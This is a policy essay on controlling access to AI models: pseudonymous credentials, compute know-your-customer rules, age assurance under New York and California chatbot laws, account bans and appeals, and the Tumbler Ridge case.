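The user proves that she calculated the pseudonym from a certified k, without revealing k. She always gets the same pseudonym at Anthropic, so Anthropic can ban it. She gets a different one at OpenAI, and the companies cannot tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same person. This protects her privacy, but it also prevents Anthropic from warning OpenAI about her. If the companies agreed to put a shared name into the formula, a ban could cover both, but they could also connect all her accounts.

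| Type of credential | Can the developer keep a banned user out? | Can it warn other developers? | Can anyone name the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proof unconnected | No | No | No |
| One pseudonym per developer | Yes | No | No |
| One pseudonym shared by all developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Either pseudonym, with a third party holding the name | Yes | Only if shared | Yes, through the third party |

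These bans last only as long as a user keeps the same secret number, k. If someone reports a lost phone and gets a new k, she also gets a new pseudonym and a clean record. The issuer can prevent this by always giving the same person the same k, but then it has to store or recalculate k and could use it to work out that person's pseudonyms.

If nobody holds the real names behind users' pseudonyms, the police cannot trace a pseudonym to a person, and identification loses much of its deterrent effect. A third party that holds the names and releases them on a court's order would restore accountability, provided that users trust it and nobody breaks into it.

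Anonymity is also harder to protect when few people hold a credential. If only a dozen people are certified to test flight-control systems, a request about a particular aircraft may identify who sent it, and so may the payment card on the account. Privacy-preserving credentials therefore suit the lower tiers best, where there are many users and each can do less damage. A developer has good reason to require names from the few users who want a model that writes and runs exploits.

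### Customers who buy computing power

People can run an open-weight model or train a new one without an account with a developer, but they still need processors. Some researchers therefore want the companies that sell or rent processors to check who their customers are.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes know-your-customer checks as one part of a system for halting dangerous AI training worldwide. Sellers would verify the identity of anyone buying advanced chips and later verify where the chips were, while a global registry tracked the supply. The paper's larger aim is a "pause button" for AI development, which many people who favour customer checks would not support.

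The checks would apply only to very large amounts of computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposed limits of 10²⁵ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of connected chips. At full speed, a group at the second limit would reach the first in about 28 hours, and a group a hundredth of that size would take about 116 days. A customer could therefore avoid a rule based only on group size by using fewer chips for longer. They could avoid a rule based on total use by dividing the work among several providers, unless those providers compared records. The limits would also need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

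Such a check has an advantage over a passport check because a cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses, even if it cannot see the purpose. But running an existing model takes far less computing than training one, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many ordinary businesses. Customer checks could help slow the training of new dangerous models but would do little about models people have already downloaded.

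The United States has come close to requiring these checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting requirement drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity requirement rested on an order Trump signed in 2021, during his first term. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025, so neither requirement was in force. Sanctions and export controls already forbid sales to certain customers, so cloud companies have a reason to compare names with government lists, but that is a much narrower duty than establishing who every large customer is.

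## Access that depends on age

An age check can be simpler than a full identity check, because the developer only needs to know whether a user is old enough. Chatbot companies use age mainly to protect teenagers from the chatbot. They restrict sexual and romantic conversation, characters that act as friends or partners, and material that might encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They seldom use age to restrict capabilities that endanger other people. OpenAI's cyber programme does require individual applicants to be at least 18, but knowing someone's age is little help in predicting whether they would attack a hospital's network.

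In a survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (cited in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). In a RAND study, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (also cited in Yanes, 2026). Some of them may have had nobody else to ask, so a rule against emotional conversation could cut off help as well as prevent harm.

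### Three ways to establish age

ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's guide to the state's social media rules, distinguishes three methods of age assurance. Verification takes a date of birth from a government document or an official record. Estimation uses software to gauge age from a selfie, a short video or a voice recording. Inference relies on other information, such as account activity or details linked to an email address.

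Verification is the most precise method, but it has the usual drawbacks of document checks. Estimation needs no document, but people of the same age can look years apart. Inference takes no effort from the user, but the company has to analyse their behaviour.

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up the device. Apps then receive one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The app's developer never sees an identity document, but the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered at setup.

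Services also need a rule for users whose age is unclear. OpenAI acknowledges that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and it puts people in its under-18 version when it isn't confident, so some adults may be restricted unnecessarily. Tech Policy Press' *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* points out that New York's social media rules let a platform presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that she is a minor. Some children may therefore be treated as adults.

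### How ChatGPT and Character.AI separate teenagers

In August, OpenAI launched a separate version of its chatbot for minors, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users get this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she is active, her patterns of use and how long the account has existed. Its prediction can override the birth date she gave at sign-up. A new prediction can also move an account out of the adult version after it has had that version for months.

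An adult whom the system has moved to the teen version can regain the adult version by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, the verification company. In Italy, Persona may require both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was placing some adults in the teen version, and that some of them saw the verification as an invasion of privacy.

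OpenAI's rules for the teen version of ChatGPT forbid romantic language, any hint that ChatGPT has feelings, and replies that foster emotional dependence. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of youth, Lauren Jonas, as saying that the model shouldn't call itself a friend. The teen version also reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and unhealthy dieting advice. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break, and if they seem to want a shortcut on homework, ChatGPT is meant to guide them through the steps instead.

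A parent who links an account can set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and study hours, when it asks guiding questions by default. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI is supposed to alert them in some high-risk situations.

Common Sense Media tested those alerts. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and spent 15 minutes discussing harming herself. The parent received no alert. Testers on other accounts talked for up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, and again no parent received an alert. Some other safeguards worked. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media considers the product an "unacceptable risk" to children.

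Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws, and a few scripted conversations can't show how often alerts fail among real families. But the testers used accounts that OpenAI already treated as teenagers', so better age checks would not have helped.

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025, after several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children. In one case, a 14-year-old had spent months talking to a character before he killed himself. Until the deadline, the company capped teenagers' chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap gradually.

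Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with Character.ai's characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one replacement for chat, in which the user picks two or three characters and a genre, then makes choices in a guided plot. Replacing chat removes the riskiest use and keeps the rest, much as New South Wales restricted late-night trips for new drivers. It also depends less than OpenAI's approach on the model behaving well through an hour of conversation. Both companies still have to work out which users are under 18.

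### How accurate the methods are near 18

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would get adult settings. The true number may be lower, because some teenagers give their real age and the system may have improved since. OpenAI was planning an adult mode with erotic content. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed the launch indefinitely.

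Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the state's limits for such errors. A method may mistake no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, 2% of those aged 14 and 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. If a service's young users were spread evenly from 13 to 17, a method that met every limit would misclassify at most 5.6% of them ((1 + 2 + 2 + 8 + 15) ÷ 5). OpenAI's reported rate of 12% is about twice that.

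The limits loosen towards 18 because it is harder to tell whether someone is under 18 when they are close to that age. NIST tested face-based age estimation in 2024 and found an average error of 3.1 years on a set of visa photos, down from 4.3 a decade earlier. An error of that size matters little for a 40-year-old, but it can make a 17-year-old pass as an adult.

Suppose a newer product has an average error of 2.4 years, with errors in both directions that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (σ) of 3 years. Let a be the user's true age and T the estimated age she needs to pass. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, then:

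share who pass = 1 − Φ((T − a) ÷ σ)

The table treats everyone as halfway through their year of age, so a 16-year-old counts as 16.5. It compares a pass mark of 18 with a more cautious one of 21.

| True age | Pass if the mark is 18 | Pass if the mark is 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31% | 7% |
| 17 | 43% | 12% |
| 18 | 57% | 20% |
| 19 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 80% | 43% |

With a threshold of 18, the software classifies almost a third of 16-year-olds as adults and 43% of 18-year-olds as children. Raising the threshold to 21 meets New York's limits for 16- and 17-year-olds, but about 2.4% of 14- and 15-year-olds would still pass, just over the 2% limit. At that threshold, 80% of 18-year-olds fail and have to prove their age some other way.

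New York sets no limit on how many adults a method may reject, so a company can satisfy the rules by setting a high pass mark. Tech Policy Press objects to this, although rejected users can appeal. It also objects that the limits on classifying minors as adults apply to each method separately. If a 17-year-old can try a selfie and then an email check, each with an independent 15% chance of wrongly classifying her as an adult, she has a 28% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.85²).

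### New York's S9051B

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's chatbot law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including general-purpose assistants and companion apps. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, as well as customer service bots and research or technical tools if they can't respond on other topics.

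The law lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. Several concern dangerous output, such as sexually explicit material, promotion of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid professional help. Others concern simulated companionship. A chatbot must not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or bring up the user's feelings unprompted. It also must not use health or other personal information the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

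A company may provide these features only to a user it has determined, by an approved method, not to be a minor. It must therefore check a user's age or leave the features off. The law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. On its own, that definition could reward companies that never ask, but the final law requires a company to meet both conditions. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a business group's memo on an earlier version, called the two provisions contradictory.

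An adult who declines the check therefore gets the restricted version too. The restrictions also cover helpful behaviour, such as a tutoring chatbot using what a 15-year-old told it last week about her dyslexia. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

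New York's chatbot law uses the age-assurance methods in the state's social media rules, which take effect on 25 January. Until then, companies may use any reasonable method that guards against evasion and keeps little data. They may accept a user's own statement of age only if she says she is a minor. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They may use the information only to determine age and must delete it immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

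### California's SB 1119

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it would in effect ban minors from the technology. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he argued that young people can't prepare for a world full of AI if the state prevents them from using it.

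SB 1119 (full text in GovBuddy, 2026) applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. It determines age from the phone's age bracket if there is one, and otherwise by the standard in California's social media law.

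By default, a child's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks. California prohibits only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context, whereas New York prohibits flattery outright. California also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

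Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also commission independent audits, the first by January 2029 for existing products. Smaller companies are exempt from audits until 2032.

| | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Without an age check | "Unsafe" features off for everyone | Child protections on for everyone |
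| Can a parent loosen the rules? | No | Yes, for memory, notifications and time limits |
| Penalties | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Other remedies | Attorney general can seek damages and deletion of unlawfully obtained data and models trained on it | Public prosecutors can sue; so can a harmed child or parent |
| Data rules | Delete age-check data immediately after use | No sale of children's chatbot data or advertising targeted with personal details from chats |
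| Start | 1 January 2027 | Most duties on 1 July 2027 |

A company that excludes children from its chatbot avoids most of California's duties. It has to check ages and publish how it does so, but it needs no parental controls, child safety policy or audit. Excluding children may be much cheaper for a small company than building a safe teen version. The law could therefore lead some companies to exclude children, which Newsom wanted to avoid.

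### Other states and countries

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. By July, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Colorado's law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and Eichen and Leong think largely the same methods will satisfy both Colorado's law and California's.

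Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require age checks and bar minors from AI companions. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

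### What happened in Britain and Australia

Britain has required strong age checks on pornography sites since 25 July 2025. Visits to Pornhub from Britain then fell by 47% in about two weeks, according to the analytics company Similarweb. Proton, which sells a virtual private network (VPN), reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% when the checks began. A VPN can help users evade the checks by routing their traffic through another country, so a website may treat someone in Leeds as if she were in the Netherlands.

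These figures overlap, because a British visitor who uses a VPN is not counted as British, so the true fall in viewing was smaller than 47%. The figures also do not separate children from adults, and many adults probably installed a VPN to avoid showing a passport to a pornography site. Some users got past Discord's face check by pointing the camera at a video-game character.

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since 10 December 2025. In January 2026, eSafety announced that the platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies can find many young users when a regulator requires it. But the total may count one child several times, and it leaves out children whom the platforms never identified and those who opened new accounts with a false age. It also doesn't measure whether the children slept better or came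 to less harm.

Users can get around chatbot age checks in similar ways. New York's law covers users who are physically in the state, but a teenager in Buffalo with a VPN may seem to be in Ohio. She could also borrow her brother's verified account, where OpenAI no longer runs the age prediction that might detect the switch. New York's social media rules require an age-check method to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it. Tech Policy Press considers such a figure meaningless unless the rules specify which tricks testers must try, because a system that detects printed photos might still miss borrowed passports.

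Even imperfect checks can protect a child who isn't trying to evade them. Many teenagers would probably accept the default version of ChatGPT, particularly for homework. Those most attached to an AI companion have the strongest reason to evade the checks, and they may also be at the greatest risk.

### Whether a line at 18 is graduated

Most of these schemes have two tiers. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same basic version of ChatGPT, and both get the adult version at 18, regardless of what they have learned. This is more like a minimum age for buying a gun than like graduated driver licensing, which has supervised and restricted stages. Teenagers whose chatbots have never been allowed to flatter them or claim to care about them have had little practice dealing with chatbots that do.

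California has a few intermediate steps. Users aged 16 and older may store conversations and return to them, as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile of the user. Companies must let parents block a child under 16 from the chatbot entirely, but the law doesn't require this control for older teenagers. The phone's four age brackets would also make it easy for a developer to offer different versions at 13 and 16.

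Parental controls come closest to a supervised stage. A mother could keep the one-hour limit at 13, extend it at 15 and allow memory at 16 if her son seems to be coping well. She can judge that better than a company that knows only his age. But a child whose account isn't linked to a parent's stays on the default settings until 18, however mature he is. Access isn't gradual either if a parent never looks at the settings or loosens them all at once.

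New York's social media law lets a parent consent to a personalised feed, but its chatbot law has no equivalent, so the same rules apply to all users under 18. The lack of a parental consent option protects children whose parents are careless or absent, but it makes less sense for memory, which can help a 17-year-old study, than for sexual content or encouragement of self-harm.

None of the schemes requires a teenager to show any skill, and it's hard to think of a good test. A quiz could check whether she knows that a chatbot makes mistakes or that it hasn't been shown to have feelings, but knowing this would not necessarily stop her from becoming dependent on it. Widening access gradually, with a parent who notices how she is doing, is probably more useful than a test.

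### Free speech and privacy

Opponents of age checks argue that a company can't identify the children among its users without checking the adults too. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects to New York's social media rules for this reason. It says that making everyone hand over sensitive information creates a target for thieves and a way to track what people do online. NetChoice would leave the decision to parents, and has won injunctions against similar laws in California and Arkansas.

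The privacy group EPIC's *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025) suggests a partial solution, in which platforms turn the restricted features off for everyone and check age only when someone asks to turn them on. Adults who never want those features never have to prove their age. Both chatbot laws permit this, but it works less well in New York, where the restricted features include memory and personal opinions, which many adults use every day.

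Companies' own adoption of age checks weakens the claim that such checks are impractical. The New York attorney general's office, quoted by The Independent, said Instagram and other platforms were already adopting age assurance, which showed that it was technically and financially feasible. The office added that voluntary adoption had not protected minors well enough.

Deleting the evidence of a user's age reduces the risk of theft, but a record of the check can remain. New York's social media rules require platforms to record each user's age status, and how and when the platform established it, and to keep that record for at least five years, according to Inside Privacy. Such a record is far less sensitive than a passport photo. Inferring age requires no document, but it involves analysing what people talk about and when. A ChatGPT user who objects to that can verify her age instead, if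 OpenAI offers the option on her account, but she then has to send Persona an image of her face or her ID.

The free-speech objection is stronger against some restrictions than others. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, because states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them. That reasoning supports age checks for erotic chat. It gives much less support to a ban on AI systems offering minors opinions or flattery, which anyone may lawfully offer a child in person.

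New York could reply that it is regulating a product's design rather than anyone's speech, since no person holds the opinions a chatbot expresses. Courts have not settled whether that distinction holds. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing the lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death, declined to accept at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech. Even if the output isn't speech, adults have an interest in receiving information without identifying themselves. New York's law would be easier to defend if it restricted only the features most clearly linked to harm, because fewer adults would have to prove their age to use an ordinary assistant.

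## Withdrawing access after misuse

Revocation is meant for cases that vetting misses, such as an applicant who passes a careful check and is found a month later using the model to break into a bank. It matters even more for ordinary chatbot accounts, which people can usually open without any vetting.

### From flag to ban

The process usually starts with software that detects misuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among its tools. Hash-matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal images. It reliably finds copies of those images but can't recognise new ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse material, and 84% of them came from hash matches, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*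 (2026). There is no list of codes for conversations in which someone plans an intrusion or a shooting, so a classifier has to judge what the words mean, and it makes more mistakes than hash-matching does.

An employee may then read the flagged conversation if the company has kept it. If a customer is exempt from data retention, a filter can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can later check whether 40 harmless-looking requests add up to an attack. The reviewer may also need facts that only the user has, such as whether the user has a contract that permits testing the system being probed.

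OpenAI bases penalties partly on the severity of the violation and the user's past conduct. A warning suits an honest tester who strayed outside the agreed scope, but it also shows a careful attacker what the monitors detect. For a vetted user, the developer can withdraw the special permission and leave access to the ordinary model in place. When one employee of a company misuses the model, the developer has to decide whether hundreds of colleagues should lose access too. It can single out the employee only if each request identifies who made it.

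A banned user can open a new account, so to keep her out the developer needs to recognize her by something that stays the same, such as a verified identity, a device or a payment card. Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or card, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Matching accounts by device or card can also block innocent people, since families share laptops and cards.

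The developer has to keep the link between a person and their account after closing the account, perhaps for years, which conflicts with deleting personal data promptly. It could calculate a scrambled code from the person's passport number, store the code and delete the passport image. But a new passport normally has a new number, so the code wouldn't match once the person replaced their passport.

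The last step is an appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and that people with individual accounts can still export their data. An appeal also depends on retained data, because a reviewer who can't see the original conversation can confirm only that the software flagged it.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

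On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members at her home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The fullest account of that decision is a letter from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had considered whether it broke the company's policies and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

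OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return. Van Rootselaar still opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public and then passed to the police. O'Leary did not explain why the system had failed to detect her. For an unknown part of those eight months, the ban therefore did little more than make her sign up again.

O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users in distress to local help, get better at detecting returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds for flagging violence. She also promised to keep strengthening the criteria for referrals. OpenAI had already loosened them with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, recognising that a user may be about to attack someone without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria,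 OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

She said only that the experts' work took place "several months ago". If OpenAI changed its criteria before the attack, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have found this one. Reviewing banned accounts takes staff time and requires the company to keep old conversations, but it covers far fewer people than monitoring every user.

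#### The lawsuits

*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits in California by November. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the school district and the province. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

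British Columbia announced its own suit in July and said on 21 September that it had filed it in California. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled the review team and that one phone call to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, could have prevented the attack. No court had tested these allegations when *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) covered the filing. OpenAI admits the ban and the second account but maintains that the case fell short of its threshold. OpenAI's position is compatible with two reviewers having disagreed.

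It is harder to establish what a call would have achieved. The police might have found grounds to seize guns, or nothing they could act on. The conversations would help to answer that, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province and wants the court to keep them sealed. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

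OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn anyone.

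Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI's lawyers answer that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

Besides having a licence, a therapist has met the patient and can ask whether she means a threat. OpenAI's reviewers had only text, which further weakens the comparison. But the free speech defence also seems to miss part of the complaint, because it applies better to an objection to what ChatGPT wrote than to an objection to what employees did after reading the conversations. If the court finds a duty to warn, it will have to avoid rewarding companies that never review conversations, since they would know of no threats to report.

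### When to tell the police

A mistaken referral to the police can do more harm than a mistaken ban, because it may bring armed officers to someone's door rather than only closing her account. Attackers are also very rare among people who write about violence, a group that includes novelists, worried parents and people frightened by their own thoughts.

Suppose software flags 100,000 users, ten of whom are planning an attack. If reviewers refer eight of the ten and 1% of the other flagged users, the police get about 1,000 names. If reviewers use looser criteria and refer nine of the ten and 5% of the others, the police get about 5,000. The police would have to look into 4,000 more people to reach one more attacker. That may be worth it if each check takes ten minutes and the attacker would have killed eight people, but not if the extra names leave officers too little time to find the attacker.

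The police can also combine a referral with information the developer lacks, such as a gun licence or an earlier call from a relative. This is a reason to refer some cases that look doubtful from the transcript alone. The main argument against referral is that people in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they expect the police to visit.

American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Federal law has generally let companies decide whether to report planned violence. The page also lists 28 emergency requests for data from governments, but not the number of warnings OpenAI volunteered to the police. If OpenAI published that number and how many of the warnings turned out to be justified, outsiders could judge whether the new criteria are too loose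 or still too strict.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher known as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse". He said he had only been reverse-engineering his own Samsung television, work he had described publicly two days earlier. The ban also cost him about $500 in prepaid credit, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese report based largely on his posts and screenshots. On 3 November, he posted an email in which OpenAI apologised, restored his access and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

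The email did not mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong. An OpenAI researcher had already written that the company's coding agent, Codex, never prohibited such work and that the line was hard to draw. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) also reports that OpenAI called the Codex blocks accidental. The banned researcher had an audience, and people were arguing publicly about his case before OpenAI reversed the ban. No AI Lockout, a campaign for fairer appeals, objects that ordinary users can only fill in a form.

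From 7 November, many more users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning, including some who paid $200 a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) called the reports unverified. The Chinese news service 新浪财经's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reported that automated systems had selected the accounts in bulk. Many of the owners had resold access, registered accounts in bulk or shared a card or device. Others said they had followed the rules and that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to banned accounts. By 9 November, OpenAI had not explained the closures or said how many there were.

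People who broke the rules also have reason to claim innocence, so these reports can't show how many of the bans were wrong. The VPN review site VPNLab.io adds in *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) that one closed account reportedly belonged to a member of OpenAI's cyber access programme, and that several users had their appeals rejected within minutes. That may be enough time to confirm that someone resold access, but it is hardly enough to read a security researcher's work.

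In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, the company's support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly closed some accounts. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, they told a user who was still locked out that OpenAI might have processed the appeal before fixing the issue. If so, whoever handled the appeal may have relied on the same faulty signal that caused the ban. An appeal is of little use unless someone checks that signal against other evidence.

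#### The published figures

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), No AI Lockout's copy of the totals for late 2025, and Anthropic's July 2026 update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
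| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose 25-fold. The totals combine all reasons for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so not everyone banned was dangerous. Because one person can open thousands of accounts, the 11.4 million bans also cover fewer than 11.4 million people.

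The figures give only a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake. If every reversal corrected an error and there were no other errors, the rate in early 2026 was 0.37% (42,000 ÷ 11.4 million). If bans were mistaken as often among users who never appealed as among those who did, the rate was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than someone running fake accounts in bulk. Anthropic could get a better estimate by asking independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

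OpenAI's transparency page gives no overall totals for bans or appeals, though the company reports separately under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

### What a ban cannot undo

Closing an account leaves the user with everything the model has already given them, whereas police can collect a person's guns when a judge orders their removal. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind an Iranian influence operation that had already placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The ban did not remove the articles from the sites that published them.

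An exploit saved on an attacker's own computer still works after her account is banned. If she also learned from the model how to find that kind of flaw, she needs less help next time. A competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI has banned accounts it linked to a large distillation campaign, 机器之心 reports, but it can't undo the training of the competitor's model. A developer also can't take back weights that a user has downloaded.

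How much a ban prevents therefore depends on its speed. Suppose a user needs h days of help to prepare an attack, and the developer is equally likely to detect her on any day, taking d days on average. Then:

chance of a ban before she finishes = 1 − e^(−h/d)

If a user needs three days to prepare to misuse a model, and the developer takes five days on average to detect her, the chance of catching her before she finishes is 45%, assuming detection is equally likely at any moment. If a better model cuts her preparation to one day, the chance falls to 18%. To get back to 45%, the developer would have to cut its average detection time to about 40 hours. Safeguards may therefore become too slow as models improve, even if they work exactly as before.

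A developer that has kept a banned user's conversations can still limit the damage. It can see which software flaw the user was exploiting, tell the maintainers and warn the intended victim. In an urgent case, these warnings may prevent more harm than the ban.

### What a banned user is owed

| | Banned AI user | Suspended driver in the US | Person under a gun removal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer | A road authority or court | A judge |
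| Are reasons given? | At the developer's discretion in many cases | Usually, as a legal duty | Yes, in the court order |
| Who hears a challenge? | The same company | A hearing officer or court | A judge, within weeks |
| When does it end? | Often never | After a fixed term or once conditions are met | Typically after a year at most, unless renewed |

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not take away a driving licence without due process. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), it allowed Massachusetts to suspend the licences of drivers who refused a breath test and offer them a hearing immediately afterwards. These duties bind governments, while a private company's duties to its users depend mainly on its contract with them and on consumer law.

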